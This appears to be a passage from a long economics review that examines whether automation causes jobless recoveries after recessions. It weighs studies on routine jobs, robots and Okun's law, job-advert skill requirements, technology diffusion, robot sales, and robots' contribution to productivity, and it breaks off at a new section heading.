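The most serious rival explanation for slower recoveries is the narrowing gap between women's and men's employment rates, rather than trade or technology. *Women, Wealth Effects, and Slow Recoveries* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2023) finds that the slowdown comes entirely from women's employment. During the 1970s women's employment rates were rising quickly towards men's, which sped up each recovery. As the gap narrowed, this trend faded and recoveries slowed. A comparison of American states found that women took few jobs that men would otherwise have held,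 so the rise in women's employment added to total employment. The paper's model implies that the narrowing of the gap explains 60–75% of the slowdown.

That leaves between a quarter and two-fifths of the slowdown to be explained by everything else, including automation. The same finding also undermines Jaimovich and Siu's benchmark, which applies the earlier path of routine jobs to the recoveries of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Many of the women who joined the workforce in the 1970s took office and sales jobs, which count as routine, so the benchmark partly assumes that women's employment kept growing at its old pace.

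Some evidence links the job losses to technology more directly. Bock and Fontaine (2019), in *Routine-Biased Technological Change and Hours Worked over the Business Cycle*, used quarterly American data on hours and wages from 1989 to 2017. They treat an unexpected change as automation if, in the long run, it raised output per hour and raised both the pay and the hours of professional and managerial work relative to routine work. After such a change, total hours fell, mainly because routine hours fell. Technology that raised demand for all kinds of labour alike had a much smaller effect or no clear one.

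Some of what Bock and Fontaine label automation could be offshoring. If firms found a cheaper way to send routine work abroad, that too could raise output per hour, widen the pay gap and shift hours away from routine work. Bock and Fontaine can separate a change in demand for routine workers from a change in their supply, but they can't tell whether automation or offshoring caused a change in demand.

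### Recoveries in seventeen countries

Factories and offices in Germany, Japan and Britain could buy the same machines as American ones, and middle-skill jobs were disappearing there too. If those machines cause jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had jobless recoveries as well. Graetz and Michaels (2017) tested this prediction in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, using data on 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011 and on 28 industries in each of 17 countries.

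They had only annual industry data, so they classified whole years. They counted a year as a recession if GDP shrank for most of it, and the next two years as recovery. They compared growth in hours worked in recovery years with growth in ordinary expansion years, and tested whether the gap had widened after 1985. Across all the countries combined, the gap had not widened by a statistically significant amount. GDP growth in the first year of recovery was 1.1 percentage points weaker after 1985 than before. Recent recoveries were slower, but job growth was not especially weak relative to output growth.

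Graetz and Michaels then compared industries, scoring each by how routine its work is and separately by the share of its hours in occupations that industrial robots could replace. The table shows how much the yearly growth of hours changed after 1985, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change unlikely to be due to chance (significant at the 5% level). "More routine" and "more exposed" mean one standard deviation above the average industry.

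| Change after 1985 | All 17 countries | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry, first year of recovery | −0.44 | −1.41 |
| Average industry, second year | −0.24 | −2.21* |
| Extra change in a more routine industry, first year | −0.27 | −2.01* |
| Extra change in a more routine industry, second year | +0.19 | −0.66 |
| Extra change in an industry more exposed to robots, first year | +0.30 | −2.15* |
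| Extra change in an industry more exposed to robots, second year | +1.04* | −0.51 |

The results in the American column fit Jaimovich and Siu's account. Hours recovered more slowly after 1985, and even more slowly in routine industries and in those that robots could affect most. The column for the 17 countries does not show this pattern, even though the United States is one of them. If anything, hours in industries more exposed to robots recovered faster than before in the second year. Graetz and Michaels also found no sign that recoveries had become worse for workers with mid-level qualifications.

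Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology is not causing jobless recoveries in developed countries outside the United States. That is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports. The estimates for all countries are imprecise. In the country-level data, a slowdown of 1.5 percentage points in the first year of recovery, about as large as the American one, would lie within the margin of error. They also used fixed scores, built from American occupations and each industry's mix of jobs in 1980, for every country, so the scores measure how much an industry could automate, not how much it did. The American robot figures are based on just 16 industries.

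Graetz and Michaels found a less favourable result for computers than for robots. When they ranked industries by the share of computing and communications equipment in their capital, hours worked recovered more slowly in the more computerised industries in the first year after recent recessions. The extra slowdown was 0.5 points, or 0.9 points when they excluded observations without output data, and it did not continue into the second year.

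Jaimovich and Siu reached the opposite conclusion using quarterly data on 14 Western European countries from 1971 to 2012. They compared the change in employment per head in the year after each trough with the loss during the recession. Before 1990, countries regained an average of 144% of the loss within a year. After 1990, employment per head kept falling in that year, by an average of 73% of the recession loss. Output recovered equally strongly in both periods.

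Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Graetz and Michaels used hours instead of employment, and their sample includes Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Jaimovich and Siu divide the gain in the recovery by the loss in the recession, because a 1% gain means more after a 1% fall than after a 5% fall. That is reasonable, but the ratio becomes very large when hardly any jobs are lost, and a few such cases can greatly change the average. They also did not test the role of routine work, because they had no comparable occupational data for Europe. Even if European recoveries have become more jobless, the comparison of industries gives little reason to think robots are the cause.

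Factors specific to the United States may explain the difference. Graetz and Michaels cite two explanations from other research. Mitman and Rabinovich argue that extending unemployment benefits slows hiring by raising the lowest wage people will accept, and Berger argues that weaker unions let firms replace workers more freely in recessions. Graetz and Michaels don't rule out technology in the American case, since American firms may use it differently and employers asked for more skills in job adverts where the Great Recession hit hardest.

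### Robots and Okun's law

Under Okun's law, unemployment rises when output falls below its trend, and the Okun coefficient measures by how much. If robots make firms quicker to dismiss people in a slump, or slower to hire afterwards, the coefficient should differ between countries with many robots and countries with few. Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak (2025) tested this in *Exploring the impact of automation on employment during expansions and contractions*, using data from 1996 to 2020 for 35 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

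Their main equation is

cyclical unemployment = a + b₁ × gap + b₂ × robots + b₃ × (robots × gap).

Cyclical unemployment is the unemployment rate minus its trend, in percentage points. The gap is the deviation of output from its trend, so output 2% below trend gives a gap of −0.02. Robots are counted per 1,000 people employed in 1995, and *a* is a constant for each country. The last term matters most because it lets the effect of a fall in output depend on how many robots a country has.

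For years when output was below trend, the estimates are b₁ = −55.7 and b₃ = 20.6. The estimate for b₂ is too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a country without robots, each 1% that output is below trend therefore goes with unemployment about 0.56 points above trend (−55.7 × −0.01). In a country with the sample average of 1.17 robots per 1,000 workers, the rise is about 0.32 points ((−55.7 + 20.6 × 1.17) × −0.01).

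When Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak used yearly changes instead of distances from trend, when they replaced unemployment with employment, and when they looked at industry and services separately, they also found that robots softened the effect of a downturn. For years when output was at or above trend, b₃ was −5.0 with a standard error of 5.2, so robots made no detectable difference. If robots had held back hiring, b₃ would have been positive. The economists conclude that automation preserves jobs in recessions and that their data do not support blaming it for jobless recoveries.

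The finding about recessions can only hold for countries with fairly few robots, because the equation gives absurd results for the rest. At about 2.7 robots per 1,000 workers, the last term cancels the first, and a recession no longer raises unemployment. South Korea averaged 6.77 robots per 1,000 workers, and at that level the equation implies that output 2% below trend lowers unemployment by 1.7 percentage points. Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak report that their findings hold when any single country is dropped, so South Korea isn't producing the result. But a straight line is clearly the wrong shape for the relationship, and the size of the effect is uncertain even where its direction is right.

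The finding about recoveries has a different problem. It relies on counting a year as a contraction if output is below trend and as an expansion otherwise. The American economy had been growing since the trough of June 2009, but output in 2010 was still well below its earlier trend, so 2010 would probably count as a contraction. Most of the period in which people complain of a jobless recovery is misclassified in this way, and the test for expansions mainly covers years when the recovery was already over.

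Recovery years are therefore mostly in the half where robots weaken the link between output and unemployment. If unemployment rises by 0.6 points instead of 1.1, it falls by only 0.6 points when output returns to trend. Hiring in such a recovery would look weak simply because firms had dismissed fewer people.

It is also unclear whether robots themselves change the Okun coefficient. Firms buy robots when workers are scarce, so Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak use as instruments the share of people aged 50 and over, and each country's mix of industries and occupations in 1995, before the sample begins. These predict robot numbers well, but an instrument must affect the Okun coefficient only through robots, which seems unlikely here. One instrument is the share of clerical workers in 1995. Clerical jobs are routine, and the two economists themselves argue that routine jobs are the most sensitive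 to recessions, so a country with many clerks would have a different Okun coefficient even without robots. The same objection applies to another instrument, the share of car making in GDP, because people put off buying cars in a recession.

Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak chose the instruments for each equation according to how well they did in validity tests, so their passing those tests is less reassuring. The constant for each country removes differences in average unemployment, but not differences in how strongly unemployment reacts to a slump. Germany, for example, has many robots and also pays firms to cut hours instead of staff, so the estimated effect of robots could include the effect of that scheme. The result did hold when they controlled for strict dismissal laws.

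The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. Robot numbers change slowly, and a world recession hits all 35 countries at once, so the 364 yearly observations are far from independent. The usual remedy is to cluster the errors by country, which allows for correlation among all of a country's years. Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak corrected for correlation between neighbouring years but did not cluster, because they consider the method unreliable when combined with instruments. The result would lose significance at the 5% level if the true standard error on b₃ were about two-thirds larger than reported, which is possible with this kind of data.

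Even if the estimate is right, a country could have steady employment through a recession and still have few jobs. The estimates for the level of employment are inconsistent. More robots are associated with lower employment relative to trend in one version of the equation and with faster employment growth in another. One reason Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak give for the steadiness is that countries with many robots have fewer routine jobs left to lose. If so, employment in these countries falls less in a recession partly because robots or other machines had already eliminated the vulnerable jobs.

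### Why all three can be right

The three studies cover different things. Jaimovich and Siu followed occupations in one country, Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries, and Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak compared the yearly swings of 35 economies. If a bank replaces ten tellers with ten financial advisers, the country loses ten routine jobs, but hours in banking and total employment don't change.

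Graetz and Michaels' results for the United States alone agree with Jaimovich and Siu's. The dispute is about whether the American pattern holds elsewhere. The evidence that it doesn't fits Rabensteiner and Guschanski's finding that the Great Recession slowed the loss of routine jobs in Western Europe. If employment law is part of the reason, as they suspect, the same technology could eliminate those jobs in bursts in one country and gradually in another. Total losses over twenty years might be similar, but only the first country would have jobless recoveries.

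The three studies also cover different kinds of automation. Robots work mainly in factories, but 63% of the fall in American routine employment since 1990 happened outside manufacturing. Robots could make factory employment steadier while software removed clerical jobs, and the two studies that measure exposure to robots would miss those clerical losses. The slower first year of recovery in computer-heavy industries is consistent with this. If machines do hold back hiring after recessions, office software is a more likely cause than robots, though one result from one study is thin support for that.

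None of the three teams observed a firm buying a machine in a slump, which is what the pessimists say happens. The closest evidence is a check by Graetz and Michaels on the services that industries get from their computing equipment. These services grow faster in good times and slower in bad ones, as do those from other capital, and this pattern did not change after 1985 in either the 17 countries or the United States. American firms may still have used recessions to reorganise around computers they already owned, which would cost little and not appear in figures on capital.

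## Did hard-hit places and industries automate more?

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether American cities and European industries that the Great Recession hit hard automated more than those it hit less. Sales of industrial robots, the most direct measure of factory automation, fell by almost half in the worst year.

### What American employers asked for

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for signs of automation in job adverts, reasoning that new technology changes what a firm wants from its recruits. An office that buys software to match invoices to orders no longer needs a clerk to do the matching, but it does need someone who can sort out the invoices the software rejects. It may start asking applicants for a degree.

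Hershbein and Kahn compared American metropolitan areas using a database of nearly all the job adverts that employers posted online. They estimated how hard the recession hit each area from the industries it already had and how those industries fared nationally. On this measure, a city with many car plants has a larger shock than a city with many hospitals. Actual local job losses would be a worse measure because they include jobs lost when firms replace staff with machines.

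Skill requirements rose more in harder-hit areas, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. Areas and firms that raised their requirements more also invested more in capital. The effect was strongest in routine-cognitive occupations (routine office jobs), where pay also rose relative to other occupations.

According to *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Hershbein works, most of the change came from the same firms raising their requirements for the same occupations. Firms that raised their requirements early in the recovery were also the main reason requirements stayed high after local economies had recovered. The evidence on firms' capital covers only publicly traded companies.

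Hershbein and Kahn observed the wording of job adverts and the growth of total capital, but not purchases of labour-saving machines. The summary therefore goes too far in calling their findings the first "direct" evidence that the Great Recession brought on new technology. Their definition of routine-biased change also includes moving routine work abroad, which would raise the requirements for the remaining jobs without any new machine.

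### Employers with more people to choose from

A simpler explanation for the adverts is that employers can ask for a degree in a slump because graduates are applying, even though the job itself may not have changed.

Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) tested this in *Upskilling*, using 36.2 million job adverts from the same kind of data. In 2007 about 13% of adverts asked for at least a bachelor's degree. By 2010 the share had risen by more than 10 percentage points, and it then fell as the labour market recovered. Within an occupation, each one-point rise in a state's unemployment rate was associated with a rise of 0.6 points in the share of adverts asking for a degree, and 0.8 points in the share asking for four or more years of experience. American unemployment rose by about 5 points between 2007 and 2010, so this relationship would account for roughly 3 points of the rise in degree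 requirements.

High unemployment also goes with weak sales and tight credit, either of which might change what firms ask for. Modestino and colleagues therefore studied an increase in job-seekers that had nothing to do with local business. The withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan brought an extra 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year into the civilian labour force between 2009 and 2012. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans. Because veterans might choose to live where jobs were good, Modestino and colleagues also predicted each veteran's state of residence from their state of birth, and the result held. It also held when they compared adverts by the same firm for the same job title.

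They conclude that the larger number of unemployed workers explains 18 to 25% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. The objection is therefore partly right, but by their estimate other causes account for at least three-quarters of the rise.

Hershbein and Kahn argue that opportunism is unlikely to explain their result, mainly because requirements stayed high. Firms that had raised requirements only because good applicants were plentiful would have had to lower them once those applicants became scarce. Some employers did, including one who told a reporter that managers had to be more flexible than during the recession. The relative rise in pay also counts against opportunism, since employers with plenty of applicants have little reason to pay more. This evidence is limited, though, because better-qualified recruits earn more in any case.

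Modestino and colleagues found that the national share of job adverts asking for a degree fell from its peak. Hershbein and Kahn found a lasting difference in requirements between hard-hit and lightly hit areas. These findings are compatible because that difference can last while requirements fall in both kinds of area.

### Inside American workplaces

Adverts show whom firms want to hire, which may be a small and unusual part of their workforce. *Occupational Restructuring after the Great Recession* (Bauer and Forsythe, 2025) instead used confidential data on the people firms employed, from a government survey that records the number of workers in each occupation at about 400,000 workplaces a year. The study followed workplaces from 2004–2006 into the recession and the recovery, and compared areas where unemployment had risen a lot (the 90th percentile) with areas where it had risen little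 (the 10th).

Workplaces in the hard-hit areas employed fewer people than they otherwise would have, and the loss lasted until at least 2015. They cut routine-manual jobs, such as operating machines, and became more likely to add professional and computer-related ones. They did not cut routine-cognitive jobs. (Clerical and sales jobs as a broad group did fall. Bauer and Forsythe define routine-cognitive jobs by their tasks, so the two groups only partly overlap.)

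Together with the adverts, this suggests that hard-hit American employers upgraded their routine office jobs and cut their routine factory jobs. The office changes look like reorganisation around software. The factory cuts are harder to interpret, because a plant that loses half its orders will dismiss machine operators whether or not it buys a machine. The added computer staff are the best sign that weak demand was not the only cause of these changes.

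Bauer and Forsythe also found that most of the change in employment in hard-hit areas came from workplaces that stayed open, and much less from openings and closures. Reorganisation inside surviving firms, which the opportunity-cost view also predicts, is therefore a better explanation than "cleansing", the closure of unproductive firms. Hershbein and Kahn favour cleansing without committing to one explanation, according to Dutta's summary of their paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. But they found that the same firms raised their requirements for the same occupations, which closures cannot explain.

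### Hard-hit industries in Western Europe

Rabensteiner and Guschanski compared industries instead of cities. They divided each of 15 Western European economies into eight broad industries and measured the shock to each industry by its change in value added between 2007 and 2009. The shock differed by about 16% of value added between the industries at the 10th and 90th percentiles. They scored each occupation by how routine its tasks are, and tested whether routine jobs in harder-hit industries fared worse relative to other jobs in the same industry and country.

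Routine jobs fared better in harder-hit industries. In Rabensteiner and Guschanski's preferred estimates, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the shock raised the annual growth of routine jobs (those one standard deviation more routine than the average job) by 1.97 percentage points. This result concerns the mix of jobs, but total employment in the hard-hit industries fell and took until about 2014 to catch up with the others.

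The coefficients behind the 1.97 tell a more complicated story than the headline. Adding them up gives the yearly growth of routine jobs relative to the average job in the same industry, in percentage points:

| | Before the recession | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly hit industry (10th percentile) | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Hard-hit industry (90th percentile) | −0.2 | +0.4 |

After the recession, routine jobs disappeared faster than before in the industries it had barely touched, and stopped disappearing in those it had hit hardest. Some of the speed-up may be an artefact of the survey's switch to a new classification of occupations around 2010. But the comparison cannot rule out that the recession sped up the loss of routine jobs everywhere, and that weak demand then offset this in the worst-hit industries.

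The size of the effect is also uncertain. A simple comparison, with the same controls, gives 0.8 points instead of 1.97. The larger figure comes from using the shock to the same industry in the United States as an instrument, so that local events, such as a wave of retirements in one country, do not distort the result. The data cover only eight American industries, and construction shrank more than twice as much as any other, so the 1.97 depends heavily on what happened to European builders. Rabensteiner and Guschanski checked whether routine jobs had followed similar trends in both kinds of industry before 2007 and found no significant difference. But with so few earlier years, the margins of error are wide enough to include a difference as large as the effect they report.

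Their evidence on investment is more useful because it is closer to automation. Between 2007 and 2010, the capital stock in hard-hit industries fell about 3% relative to that in lightly hit ones. The gap stayed at 2 to 3% until 2013 and then faded. The stock of information technology also seems to have lagged, by about 10% in 2012, but the difference was significant only in that year, and only at the 10% level. Workers in hard-hit industries reported less computer use, though only the estimate with the instrument is significant.

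Work in hard-hit industries became less repetitive and less standardised. Rabensteiner and Guschanski also take this as a sign of slower automation, because they think computers tend to standardise the jobs that remain. But work could equally become less repetitive because machines take over the repetitive tasks, so this is weak evidence either way.

The American and European results conflict less than they seem to. Rabensteiner and Guschanski gave each occupation a fixed routine score, so a clerk's job keeps the same score even if the employer starts asking for a degree and assigning harder tasks. Hershbein and Kahn detected that kind of change in the United States. If European offices upgraded their clerks' jobs in the same way, Rabensteiner and Guschanski would have recorded only that the clerks kept their jobs. The American and European results do conflict on manual jobs and capital.

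Rabensteiner and Guschanski attribute this to employment law, but their paper contradicts itself on the direction. They write in the introduction that routine jobs declined faster in countries with less flexible labour markets, but in the abstract that the decline was sharper where labour markets were less regulated. The results table shows that the abstract is correct and the introduction is mistaken. On the index it uses, a higher score, which means less regulation, lowers the growth of routine jobs in hard-hit industries, by 2.1 points in the instrumental-variable estimate.

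The effect of regulation is probably too weak to explain the whole gap between Europe and the United States. If the index runs from 0 to 1, as the estimates seem to assume, a severe shock raised the growth of routine jobs by about 2.2 points in Portugal, the most regulated country, and by about 1 point in Denmark, the least regulated. Without the instrument, the effect in Denmark is roughly zero. Neither estimate shows that recessions sped up the loss of routine jobs in Denmark, the only country in the sample with a labour market as flexible as the American one. The test also rests on only 15 cases, because regulation differs only between countries.

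### How fast new technology spreads

Testing whether a slump slows automation everywhere at once requires following technologies over time. In *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) assembled data on 26 production technologies, 21 in Britain and 5 in the United States, that spread at various times between 1947 and 2003. Several are clearly automation, such as numerically controlled machine tools, computer typesetting and automated inspection sensors, but others, such as medical CT scanners, are not.

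They measured speed by the yearly growth of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters:

speed = change in ln(m / (1 − m)),

where m is the share of firms that have adopted the technology. They then asked whether speed depends on the state of the economy, after allowing for the fact that new technologies spread faster in their early years. It does. When GDP per head was 1% below trend, the ratio grew by about 3.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year less.

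Suppose 20 of 100 firms have a certain machine, so the ratio of firms with it to firms without it is 20 to 80, or 0.25. In a normal year this ratio grows by 20%, and about 23 firms have the machine a year later. If GDP per head is 3% below trend, the ratio grows by only about 9% and the number of firms with the machine reaches about 21, so the technology still spreads in a slump, but at about half the pace.

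The four American technologies with continuous data from 1981 to 2003 spread most slowly in the deep recession of 1981–82, and their spread slowed again after 1990 and in 2001. For the Great Recession, Anzoategui and colleagues used data on British firms' adoption of broadband, online buying and online selling. The spread of these three technologies slowed by 75% in 2008–2009 and then settled about 10% below its average pace. They are the sort of cheap office technology that firms ought to adopt in a slump if the opportunity-cost view were right, though none of them replaces workers the way a robot does.

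Anzoategui and colleagues built a model of the American economy in which productivity depends on research and on how much firms spend on adopting new technology. They attribute much of the fall in productivity during and after the Great Recession to a sharp decline in adoption. Because the slowdown began around 2004–05, before the crisis, some economists put it down to bad luck. In the model, the early part of the slowdown came mainly from less effective research, and chance played little role.

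There is no national data series on adoption, so the adoption rates for the years after 2008 are model estimates, and they are much less certain than the finding that diffusion slows in slumps. The fees that American companies paid to license new technology from universities did fall in the recession, as the model implies. Anzoategui and colleagues do not expect every recession to do lasting harm. After 1982, cheaper credit and government spending brought output back quickly, and productivity showed no tangible damage. After 2008, interest rates were already near zero, and the slump lasted longer.

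### Robot sales in a slump

The International Federation of Robotics' yearly robot counts are the closest available measure of automation investment worldwide. Installations reached a record 126,700 in 2005, 30% more than the year before, according to the *World robotics 2006 executive summary* (2007). In 2008 factories installed about 113,300. That year began well, but orders fell sharply in many countries in the last quarter, according to the federation's *World Robotics 2009* (2009).

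Installations of industrial robots fell by 47% in 2009, to 60,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *IFR surging demand for industrial robots in 2010* calls this the lowest level since 1994 and the steepest fall on record. Output fell by a few per cent in the worst-hit rich countries that year, so robot purchases fell many times further than demand for what robots make. Åke Lindqvist, the federation's president at the time, said the crisis had "stopped" the trend towards automation, which was now continuing, according to Vision Systems Design's *Automotive industry drives industrial robot market recovery*.

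Robot installations rebounded much more than the federation had forecast. During 2010 it expected about 76,000 installations that year, and more than 100,000 only by 2013. Installations reached about 115,000 in 2010, according to Drives & Controls' *Global sales of robots doubled in 2010*, and so regained their 2008 level in a single year.

This shows that many firms had postponed their purchases rather than cancelled them, but not that the slump made them automate more. Factories installed about 175,000 robots in 2009 and 2010 together, compared with the 226,600 they would have installed at the 2008 rate. Even after the rebound, they were some 50,000 robots short, which is more than 5% of all the robots at work in 2005. Later installations could have made up the difference only by exceeding the level they would have reached without the slump, and nobody knows what that level was.

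Robot sales in Asia rose by 127% in 2010, to about 67,000, and in the Americas by 87%, to about 17,000, according to Manufacturing Automation's *Robot sales soar in 2010; peak levels expected for 2011*. Sales in Europe rose by 45%, to 30,000, and remained below their 2007 and 2008 peaks. China and South Korea were among the main sources of growth, though output did not fall in either country in 2009. If the slump itself had pushed firms to automate, one would expect sales to have risen most in the places that suffered most.

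Robots per worker, a common measure of automation, can give the opposite impression because it rises when firms cut jobs in a recession, even if nobody buys a robot. If a factory with 10 robots and 100 workers dismisses 20 people, it goes from 10 robots per 100 workers to 12.5. The number of new robots is the better measure of firms' decisions to automate.

Robot purchases collapsed in 2009 but held steady worldwide in the pandemic recession. Factories installed about 384,000 robots in 2020, almost the same number as in 2019, as growth in China made up for falls in other large markets. The International Federation of Robotics reports that South Korea's installations have stayed near 31,000 a year since 2019. Neither recession produced a surge in robot purchases while it lasted.

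The federation's figures for 2025, published in September 2026, show that the world total now depends little on the business cycle in the rich countries. Five million robots were in use, 9% more than a year before and more than double the number seven years earlier. A little over 600,000 were installed in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 of them, 20% more than in 2024. Installations rose by about 59,000 in China and about 60,000 worldwide, so total installations in the rest of the world hardly changed.

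Within that flat total, American installations rose by 12%, while Japan's fell by 19% and Germany's by 8%. Installations in the European Union as a whole fell by 11%, according to *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026). Single industries affect the figures a great deal. Installations in Chinese car making rose by 38% in 2025, and those in Brazil's car industry more than tripled, which the federation thinks was most likely due to investment by Chinese car makers. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. Its 2010 forecast was far too low, and a recession before 2029 could easily make this one too high.

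## How much automation adds to productivity and GDP

A surge in robot purchases after a slump would help the recovery only if robots add a lot to output within a few years. The best-known estimate, which covers the years before the 2008 crisis, is that robots added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth. Later estimates have mostly been lower.

### The study behind the headline figure

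In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) used data on 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007 to test whether output per hour grew faster in industries that added more robots per hour worked. Because booming sales can also lead an industry to buy robots, they used two instrumental variables, both based on the kind of work each industry does.

Graetz and Michaels use two instruments. The first is the share of an industry's working hours in 1980 that went to occupations robots later became able to take over. According to their summary for the LSE, this share strongly predicts which industries added robots between 1993 and 2007. It does not predict productivity growth in the years before robots arrived, which suggests that productivity in industries with a high share was not already growing faster for other reasons. The second instrument is the share of an industry's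 tasks that involve reaching and handling, which industrial robots typically do.

"Robots at Work" (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which covers 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Without the extra robots, output per hour in 2007 would have been about 5.1% lower. Total factor productivity also rose, and output prices fell, so customers shared in the gains. Total employment did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but low-skilled workers' share of it did.

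*Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, the researchers' own summary of their study, attributes one-sixth of productivity growth in these countries and more than a tenth of GDP growth to robots. The share of GDP growth is smaller because GDP also grew through extra hours of work. The study is almost certainly the source of the International Federation of Robotics' 10% figure. Its sample includes the United States, Australia and South Korea, so the federation is wrong to call the countries European.

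Much of Europe was in recession in 1993, and most of the 17 countries were near the top of a boom in 2007. The estimate therefore describes a long expansion rather than a recovery, and the sample excludes the Great Recession.

### How much depends on a few industries

Transport equipment accounted for about 45% of the world's robots in 2021, and electronic, electrical and optical equipment for another 30%, according to *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies* by Cette, Spiezia and Nobile. Cross-industry studies therefore compare a few industries that have many robots with a lot that have hardly any.

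Graetz and Michaels dealt with this by ranking industries by how many robots they had added, and using each industry's rank instead of the number. *Robots at work? Pitfalls of industry-level data*, by Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, showed that the ranking treats two very different gaps as equal. The median industry added 0.087 more robots per million hours worked than the industry at the 5th percentile, while the industry at the 95th percentile added 7.823 more than the median, a gap almost 90 times as large.

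The implied gains from robots look implausibly large. In the 2015 version of the study, moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises productivity by 0.873 on a logarithmic scale, so moving the 45 places from the 5th percentile to the median raises it by about 0.39, or 48%. But that move adds only 0.087 robots per million hours, which is one robot for about 6,800 people who each work 1,700 hours a year. One robot can't raise the productivity of that many people by 48%, so the ranking must also reflect other differences between industries that use robots and industries that don't.

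When Bekhtiar and colleagues limited the sample to manufacturing and mining, where firms use robots, the estimated effect of robots on productivity roughly halved and the effect on prices was no longer statistically significant. They also found that the reaching-and-handling instrument is flawed because it does not shift robot use in the same direction in every industry, as an instrument must.

That test removes the industries with the fewest robots. The evidence from the opposite test, which leaves out car making and electronics, is weaker. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and found that those excluding the industries, firms or places with the most robots were slightly larger. The difference is no longer significant when Schneider drops the estimates that had to be converted for comparison. The positive results therefore do not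 seem to depend on car makers and electronics firms, but this test is rough because the studies exclude different things.

Diminishing returns would explain why the effects are larger without the heaviest users. A factory automates the easiest and most profitable tasks first, so the hundredth robot adds less than the tenth. Schneider found other signs of diminishing returns. Estimates based mostly on data from after 2007 are smaller than earlier ones, although robots improved and became more common in those years. Almeida and Sequeira, whose work Schneider reviews, extended the data of Graetz and Michaels to 2017 and found that the effect on productivity fell by more than half between the first decade and the second. The second decade, 2008 to 2017, is the better guide to recoveries because it includes the Great Recession and the recovery from it.

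The effect is also positive in other panels of industries. Kromann, Malchow-Møller and colleagues (2020), in *Automation and productivity*, studied nine countries and found that TFP is more than 6% higher where robot use is one standard deviation higher, with employment unchanged or higher. This is a difference between industries with very different numbers of robots, and it doesn't translate into a yearly growth rate.

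### Two ways of counting, far apart

Cette, Devillard and Spiezia (2021), in *The contribution of robots to productivity growth in 30 OECD countries*, applied the effects estimated by Graetz and Michaels to each country's robot numbers from 1975 to 2019. The contribution was significant in Germany and Japan between 1975 and 1995, in France and Italy in the following decade, and in several Eastern European countries after 2005. These results don't independently support the 0.36 figure, because the size of the effect comes from the same study.

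In their later paper, Cette, Spiezia and Nobile set a second method beside the first. It is the standard way of accounting for any kind of capital:

contribution = robots' share of national income × growth in robots per hour worked.

If income from robots is 0.02% of GDP and the number of robots per hour worked grows by 6% a year, robots add 0.02% × 6%, or 0.0012 percentage points, to annual labour productivity growth. The method assumes that a robot adds about as much to output as it costs to own, because firms buy robots until the last one only just pays for itself.

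The table gives the contribution to yearly growth, in percentage points, for six of their 29 countries. The first three columns use the effects from Graetz and Michaels, and the last uses the cost of robots.

| | 1975–1995 | 1995–2005 | 2005–2022 | 2005–2022, from robots' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.0011 |
| Germany | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.0036 |
| Japan | 0.78 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
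| France | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Italy | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.0024 |
| United Kingdom | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

The two American figures for 2005–2022 differ by a factor of about 150. Part of the gap arises because the cost method excludes TFP by design, and TFP makes up about three-quarters of the larger figure. Without TFP, the larger figure is 0.04, still more than 30 times the smaller one.

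Cette and colleagues suspect that the federation's data undervalue robots, and say that Graetz and Michaels may have overestimated the effect. Undervaluation can't explain most of the gap between the estimates. The federation estimates that a robot with its peripheral equipment can cost three times as much as the robot alone, but tripling the American figure would still leave it below a tenth of 0.04. The cost method probably underestimates the effect, because it misses anything a firm gains by rebuilding its production line around the robots. The other method probably overestimates it, for the reasons Bekhtiar and colleagues found. The remaining range is wide, and most of it is well below 0.36.

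### What 85 studies say together

Schneider's pooled results also suggest a weak link between robots and productivity. Because the 85 studies measure the two in different ways, Schneider converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely they move together when other factors are held constant. The simple average is 0.09, but it drops to 0.01 when the more precise estimates get more weight. By a common rule of thumb in economics, anything below 0.07 is too weak to count even as a small effect.

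A gap like that usually means researchers and journals favour positive results. By one of Schneider's calculations, a significantly positive estimate is almost 20 times as likely to appear in print or as a working paper as a significantly negative one, and about six times as likely as a positive estimate that falls short of significance.

Across the 977 estimates that relate a percentage change in robots to a percentage change in productivity, the average after correcting for this bias is 0.003. This implies that doubling the number of robots would raise productivity by about 0.2%. The average may understate the gains for firms that own robots, because the most precise estimates tend to come from large samples of firms, most of which have none. In such a sample, even a very useful machine explains little of the difference in productivity between firms. The effect on GDP, however, also depends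 on how many firms use robots.

Schneider works for the VDMA, the German machine builders' association, whose members would have welcomed a larger number.

### How much firms spend on robots

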